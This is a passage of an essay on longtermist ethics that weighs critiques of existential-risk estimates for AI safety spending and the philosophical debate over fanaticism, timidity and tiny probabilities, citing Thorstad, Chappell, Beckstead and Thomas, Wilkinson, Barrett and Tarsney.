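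Ten billion lives a century may also be too many. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without an extinction. With 30 billion future people, Greaves and MacAskill's billion dollars would save 0.03 lives per $100, about as many as bednets do. The projection assumes that low fertility lasts for centuries, and Thorstad grants that it could be wrong. He also reruns Tarsney's cubic growth model with slower settlers, who take a thousand years to build up each colony before moving on. The risk then has to be below 0.145% a century, about a ninth of the original limit.

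### The time of perils

The last row of the table above assumes the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. This would support the larger numbers. Thorstad thinks it is the best way to combine a high present risk with an astronomical value for reducing it, but the dangerous period has to be short. With a risk of 20% a century until the danger passes and 0.01% a century afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, three if it lasts twenty, and a tenth of one if it lasts fifty. The value falls because, in a long dangerous period, humanity will probably die out later even if it survives this century.

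Thorstad finds three arguments for the hypothesis unconvincing. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would reduce the risk by such a large factor. Greater unity, for example, would have a limited effect. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a single world government would protect fewer than seven times as many people as either of their governments does now.

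Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that societies should spend more on safety as they become richer, because extra consumption then matters less to them and survival matters more. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of risk, when the main worries are about technology. The model also assumes that societies will spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay.

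Others expect settling other planets to make humanity safe. That would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 this century. A hostile AI or an engineered disease capable of killing everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth argument, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks, because it raises too many questions for one paper. That leaves a large gap in his case against Greaves and MacAskill, whose main example is AI. If a good outcome with AI would make later centuries safe, then the time of perils hypothesis is most plausible for interventions like AI safety work.

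### How much credence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, objects that it isn't enough to show that the time of perils hypothesis is doubtful. Expected value is an average over every model we take seriously, so a 1% credence in extremely high stakes can outweigh a 99% credence in low ones. For example, someone who is 99% confident in the first row of the table above and 1% in the last should expect AI spending to save about 0.85 lives per $100, which is 34 times as many as bednets would save.

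Chappell is right about the arithmetic, but the average depends heavily on the credence. If the credence is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, the average is 0.058 lives, hardly more than the 0.05 in the first row.

Thorstad replied in a December 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He calls Chappell's move the "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone who uses it offers no new evidence for a disputed claim, but says that the claim deserves at least some nontrivial probability and relies on the size of the stakes. Thorstad responds with a "time of carols" hypothesis, on which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would happily give it a probability below 10^-100. There are countless such claims about the far future, and most must have very low probabilities because they can't all be true. The time of perils hypothesis itself combines the claims that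 risk is now 10–20% a century, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and that it will then stay low for a million years or more.

Thorstad applies the point to the seat belt passage. He grants that the comparison may be plausible when the only uncertainty is ordinary and empirical. But each additional low-probability claim makes the whole scenario less likely, and several together could take it below even Monton's threshold of 5 × 10^-16. Suppose that the case needs several independent claims, each with a probability of 1%. For the billion dollars, the chance starts at 1 in 100,000, falls to 10^-15 after five claims, just above the threshold, and drops below it after a sixth. For a $10,000 donation, the chance starts at 1 in 10 billion and drops below the threshold after the third claim.

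The restricted estimate doesn't depend on that many uncertain claims. With a 1% credence in the time of perils, a billion dollars has about a 1 in 10 million chance of saving a long future. That is far above Monton's threshold, though smaller than the 1 in 3 million chance that a seat belt saves a driver's life on a 500-mile trip. Thorstad also counts doubts about decision theory and moral duty among the uncertain claims. Those less clearly belong in the same calculation, since doubting that we should maximise expected value does not make a catastrophe harder to prevent.

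In the comments, Chappell protested that Thorstad had misread him, since he had been explaining how expected value works, not arguing for a particular probability. Thorstad's paper had called the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive", but an inconclusive case is compatible with a credence of 1% or more, and only a negligible credence would keep the expected stakes low. Chappell also denied that the carols were remotely as credible as the time of perils, and said that neither side could treat its starting probabilities as the default. He does not think every claim deserves a nontrivial probability, and is inclined to dismiss Pascal's mugger by giving his claim a vanishing probability. Thorstad answered that academic readers already understand uncertainty, and that his paper had not given adequate grounds for a specific number.

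Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that people generally want humanity to survive and may work towards lasting safety, while there is little reason to think many people will always want endless carols. That is a good reason to take the time of perils more seriously than an arbitrary story, but it does not show that the risk could stay at 0.01% a century for ten thousand centuries, as the restricted estimate roughly requires.

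### Credences too imprecise to compare

Thorstad and Chappell disagree about which probabilities to use. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), which Tarsney cites as a version of the epistemic challenge, raises the possibility that our evidence about the far future doesn't support any exact probability. Philosophers represent this uncertainty with a set of probability functions, each of which fits the evidence. One option is clearly better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every function in the set. If the ranking differs between functions, we may have no grounds for ranking the options.

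Suppose that on one probability function a billion dollars of AI safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and that on another it raises the risk by the same amount because the research speeds up a dangerous technology. With 10^14 future people, the expected result ranges from 100 lives saved per $100 to 100 lives lost. Bednets fall in between, so neither option is better. Safety work can plausibly backfire like this. As Thorstad notes, Ord opposes research on deflecting asteroids because people could use the same technology to steer one towards the Earth.

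This challenge is separate from the fanaticism objection. It would be just as serious if the money had an even chance of making a difference, and ignoring small probabilities would not remove it. It also isn't a reason to fund bednets instead, because their effects on the far future are hard to predict too.

Chappell's averaging argument does not settle the matter either. He suggests that if we give some credence to being clueless and some to knowing which actions help, we should act on the latter. Anthony DiGiovanni replied in a comment that a small improvement doesn't decide an imprecise comparison. If the example's range of −100 to 100 becomes −99 to 101, the value of bednets still falls within it.

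Greaves and MacAskill reply that no plausible degree of imprecision would undermine their argument. They doubt that any reasonable set would contain a function on which AI spending saves only 0.001 lives per $100, though they concede that this is less clear than the claim that nobody should hold such a view as a precise credence. To succeed, the reply must also exclude functions on which the spending does harm. Even without those, it is not hard to get a figure as low as 0.001. If the overall risk is a constant 20%, the AI risk is 0.1%, and a billion dollars removes 0.01% of the AI risk instead of 1%, the spending saves 0.0005 lives per $100.

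## What it costs to reject fanaticism

If spending on AI safety is much less likely to avert a catastrophe than Greaves and MacAskill estimate, they may have to rely on the theoretical part of their reply, where they argue that theories that avoid fanaticism have worse faults.

### A series of good trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on her deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of giving her ten years. She accepts, and he offers another swap. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of winning by 0.999, so each looks like an excellent deal.

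| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 11,507 | 10^11,507 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1.9 × 10^-22 |

After 50,000 trades she is almost certain to die that night.

There are three ways to respond. We can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). We can hold that at least one of the trades is not an improvement, which is timidity. Or we can deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first.

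The choice doesn't depend on the particular numbers or on expected value. If a theory is not timid, a large enough prize can always make up for a slight fall in the chance of winning. A finite number of slight falls can lower that chance from certainty to any probability above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is then better than the original sure thing, however good the sure thing was.

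A theory can be timid because it sets a limit on value, is extremely averse to risk, or ignores small probabilities. Ordinary risk aversion does not make a theory timid. Lara Buchak's theory of risk, for example, gives extra weight to bad outcomes, but a large enough prize still outweighs them unless there is a limit on how much prizes can count.

### What timidity implies

Rejecting even one of the devil's trades conflicts with judgments that seem hard to deny. Suppose that, on a timid theory, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of triggering a rescue that saves 1,000 people. We then redesign the rescue so that it saves 10,000 people 99 times out of 100 and 999 people the other time, which is surely better. We redesign it again, to save 100,000 people or, if it fails, 998. After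 a thousand changes like this, it saves 10^1003 people 99 times out of 100 and otherwise nobody. Each change seems to be an improvement, but the result is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people, which on the timid theory is no better than the original raffle.

Timidity also makes our choices depend on things we cannot affect. If value has an upper limit, how much we can add depends on how much already exists. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could be almost worthless because wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has some version of this problem, at least for goods whose value does not depend on how far away they are.

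Limits on value lead to extreme risk aversion too. If 10^10 years of happy life would bring someone very close to the limit, a coin toss between those years and an hour of misery could be better than one between 10^80 happy years and an hour and a second of misery. Theories that ignore probabilities below some threshold avoid this result because each outcome of a coin toss has a probability of one half. But they have the strange implication that creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

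### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Hayden Wilkinson (2022) accepts fanaticism because he finds the implications of rejecting it worse. His main example is Dyson's Wager. A donor with $2,000 can buy bednets that will certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. It has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson shares the intuition that it is wrong to favour the research, but he thinks we should favour it anyway. His argument for fanaticism does not assume that we should maximise expected value.

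One of his arguments is a version of the devil's trades. He admits that some people will find it easier to reject a trade than to accept fanaticism, so he adds arguments from consistency. Suppose that no prize at odds of one in a trillion is better than saving a thousand people for sure. If a large enough prize at those odds is better than saving one person, then multiplying both payoffs by a thousand changes the ranking, although their proportions stay the same. If no prize at those odds is better than even the smallest sure good, then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial good at the higher one. Theories with a limit on value change their rankings with scale, while theories that ignore small probabilities have this abrupt cutoff.

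The Egyptology objection is that what we should do now cannot depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. It comes from population ethics, where philosophers use it against the view that we should maximise average welfare. *In Defense of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives a simple example of how it applies to fanaticism. Each column is one of five equally likely possibilities, and the numbers are counts of happy lives. The background is what happens elsewhere regardless of our choice.

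| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe option plus background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Risky option plus background | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With the background included, the safe option gives an equal chance of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 lives, and the risky option gives an equal chance of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000. The risky option must now be better by stochastic dominance, the principle that replacing a possible outcome with a better one at the same probability improves a gamble. Someone who prefers the safe option on its own therefore has to change her mind because of events she can't affect. Wilkinson shows that this can happen however small the chance of the large payoff, if she is uncertain enough about the background.

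In the Indology objection, someone who rejects fanaticism is unsure how well the people of the ancient Indus Valley civilisation lived, though years of research could tell her exactly. She knows that, whatever she learns, she will conclude that the risky option is no better than the safe one. But until she does the research, she has to say that it is better. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

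The arguments need different premises, and someone who rejects fanaticism has to deny at least one in each row.

| Argument | Premises |
|---|---|
| Devil's trades | "Better than" is transitive; a large enough prize can make up for a slight fall in probability |
| Scale | Multiplying every value by the same number does not change the ranking; tiny differences in probability do not matter enormously |
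| Egyptology | Stochastic dominance; neither unaffected events nor our uncertainty about them should change the ranking |
| Indology | Stochastic dominance; adding a known background does not change the ranking; if we know what we would conclude after learning more, we should conclude it now |

### Fanatics have the same problems

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Jeffrey Russell examines Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant events and Wilkinson's Indology argument. He finds that the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism as well.

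His proof for distant events uses the St. Petersburg game. Let W be a game that creates 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. X and Y each create one life fewer at each probability: 1, 3, 7 and so on. By stochastic dominance, W is better than X and better than Y. If distant events don't matter, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there. But an extra coin toss can link the games as follows, where *w* is the number of lives that W creates:

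| Extra coin | X | Y | X and Y together | W in both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2*w* − 1 | 2*w* | 2*w* |
| Tails | 2*w* − 1 | 1 | 2*w* | 2*w* |

X and Y still have the right probabilities, but together they always create as many lives as two copies of W. So neither combination can be better than the other, and we must give up either stochastic dominance or the principle about distant events.

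Fanatics also violate the principle behind the Indology objection. They must value a game like W above any finite number of lives, and so above every result it could produce. Suppose they compare two separate, equally good games of this kind. Whatever the second game produces, they will wish they had the first instead, but they cannot conclude in advance that the first is better.

Russell shows that restricted versions of these principles do support fanaticism. For example, we could limit the principle that distant events don't matter to gambles with a finite number of possible outcomes. Barrett replies that this restriction gives up the reason for the principle, which was that events beyond our reach are irrelevant, however many ways they could have gone. I think Barrett is right, and that this weakens the Egyptology objection considerably. Russell doesn't decide whether fanaticism is true,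 and writes that all the consistent views that emerge are "very strange".

Infinite payoffs are a further problem for fanatics. If any chance of a large enough finite payoff is better than a given sure thing, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be even better. Beckstead and Thomas worry that fanatics would therefore neglect everything except the probability of an infinite payoff. They suggest that the best way to pursue one might be to help civilisation survive and flourish, which would leave much of the practical case for longtermism in place. But the main reason to prevent a catastrophe would then be the chance that our descendants discover how to create infinite value, rather than the good lives they would live.

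### The case for moderation

Monton defends discounting small probabilities partly by arguing that we only live once. Maximising expected value makes sense for someone who will face the same gamble many times, because the results will average out. Nobody lives long enough to average out one-in-a-trillion gambles. Wilkinson replies that how the world goes depends on many people's choices, and that the results of even fanatical gambles will average out if enough people take them. But this only works if the gambles are largely independent, and donations to prevent the same AI catastrophe are not.

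The simplest form of discounting fails because every outcome has a tiny probability if we describe it in enough detail, so we would have to ignore them all. Tail discounting avoids this problem because, however finely we describe outcomes, it ignores only the extremes. Barrett thinks tail discounting is much better than setting a limit on value. If the world is already close to such a limit, saving a thousand lives can rank above a 90% chance of creating 10^27 lives.

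He replies to the devil's trades by arguing that the threshold for ignoring a probability is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. In the same way, a slight fall never seems to make a probability negligible, though some probabilities clearly are. This explains why every trade looks good and the last ticket looks terrible. But anyone who rejects fanaticism must still accept that at least one trade is not an improvement, even if nobody can say which.

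Barrett leans towards a version that ignores tiny probabilities of making a large difference. Its verdicts depend only on what our choice changes, so they are the same whatever happened in Egypt. But this version can violate stochastic dominance. In the table of five possibilities, someone following it could still prefer the safe option even though the risky option gives a better spread of results for the world as a whole. An altruist who cares about how things turn out, and not about her own part in it, would find that hard to accept.

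### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which looks worthwhile, that leaves someone paying for what she could have had for free. Kosonen has argued that people who ignore small probabilities are open to one. In Barrett's illustration, the threshold is an unrealistic 5%, and there are two boxes:

| | 5% | 5% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

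Someone who ignores the 5% chances values the risky box at $20 and the safe one at $109, so she pays a little to get the safe box instead of taking the risky one for free. She then learns whether she is in the 90% case. If she is, the risky box contains $10 more than the safe one. If she isn't, it has a 50% chance of containing $1,000,000, which she no longer ignores. Either way, she pays again to switch to the risky box, which she could have had for free at the start.

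Barrett's preferred theory has another problem. Someone who follows it will accept the devil's trades one at a time, because each has only a tiny chance of making things worse than her current ticket. Eventually she will have a nearly worthless ticket and will pay to get the original back. Making the threshold vague doesn't prevent this.

But fanatics are open to a money pump as well. Suppose a fanatic has a St. Petersburg ticket and pays a small amount to swap it for a separate one whose prizes are all a dollar higher. The new ticket pays out some finite sum. She values her old ticket above any finite sum, so she will pay any finite price to get it back. Barrett considers this pump worse because there is no limit to what she can lose. People can avoid both kinds of pump by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it, so neither side gains much from these arguments.

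### Can we trust our intuitions?

Like Greaves and MacAskill, Wilkinson distrusts intuitions about very low probabilities, and he cites some evidence. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. People also overestimate some risks when examples come easily to mind.

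These studies give us good reason to distrust a feeling that a 1% risk doesn't matter, but they don't show that a prize's value should count in full when the chance of winning it is one in a trillion. At most, they remove one reason to reject fanaticism. They test how people respond to particular risks, and some arguments against fanaticism, such as those involving St. Petersburg games and infinite prizes, don't depend on intuitions about small probabilities.

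Beckstead and Thomas add that people struggle to comprehend enormous payoffs, which also counts against some of the intuitions on their own side. Nobody can picture the difference between 10^30,000 and 10^30,001 years of happy life, so the feeling that this trade is good is suspect. This doubt applies less to the raffle, whose first few steps involve ordinary numbers of people.

Beckstead and Thomas show that if we are unsure whether fanaticism is true, one popular way of handling moral uncertainty would make us fanatics anyway. This method averages the utilities that different moral theories assign, weighting each theory by our confidence in it. If even one of those theories puts no upper limit on utility, the average has no upper limit either. Beckstead and Thomas recognise that this may be a reason to reject the averaging.

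### Small changes to likely outcomes

Most of these thought experiments compare a sure thing with a long shot, but real decisions usually involve small changes in probability. A voter slightly changes the chance that a candidate wins, and AI safety spending might lower the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.099%. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that people who dislike fanaticism should extend their objection to these cases and hold that some sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however good or bad those outcomes are.

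He then proves that nobody can consistently hold this. The proof uses only three premises: preferences are not circular, a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and any outcome can be improved. The table illustrates the idea with three equally likely states, and each number in it is a count of benefits.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
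| After one choice | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two choices | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three choices | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each choice adds one benefit in every state and takes four away in one state, a different state each time. Someone who always prefers the sure benefit to a one-in-three shift in probability will make all three choices and end up with three benefits for certain, when she could have kept four. The same happens with a trillion states, where each shift is one in a trillion.

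Suppose a government always prefers saving 250,000 people to lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, whatever the risk already is. If it made that choice 100,000 times, it could save 25 billion people while the risk rose from zero to certainty. On the restricted estimate, the catastrophe would mean the loss of 10^14 lives.

Bounded utility and tail discounting both satisfy Tarsney's premises, so neither can reject every trade of this kind. A theory that rejected them all would have circular preferences, though Tarsney notes that the circles could be extremely long. If the theory ignored only probability shifts smaller than 10^-15, a circle would take at least 10^15 steps.

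None of this proves fanaticism. Tarsney can derive only a weak version of it, and only by assuming that every pair of options can be ranked. He thinks people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should accept that some pairs can't be ranked, and let their past choices constrain later ones so that their choices never form a cycle. On that view, funding AI safety may be reasonable without being better than buying bednets, which is a weaker claim than strong longtermism makes.
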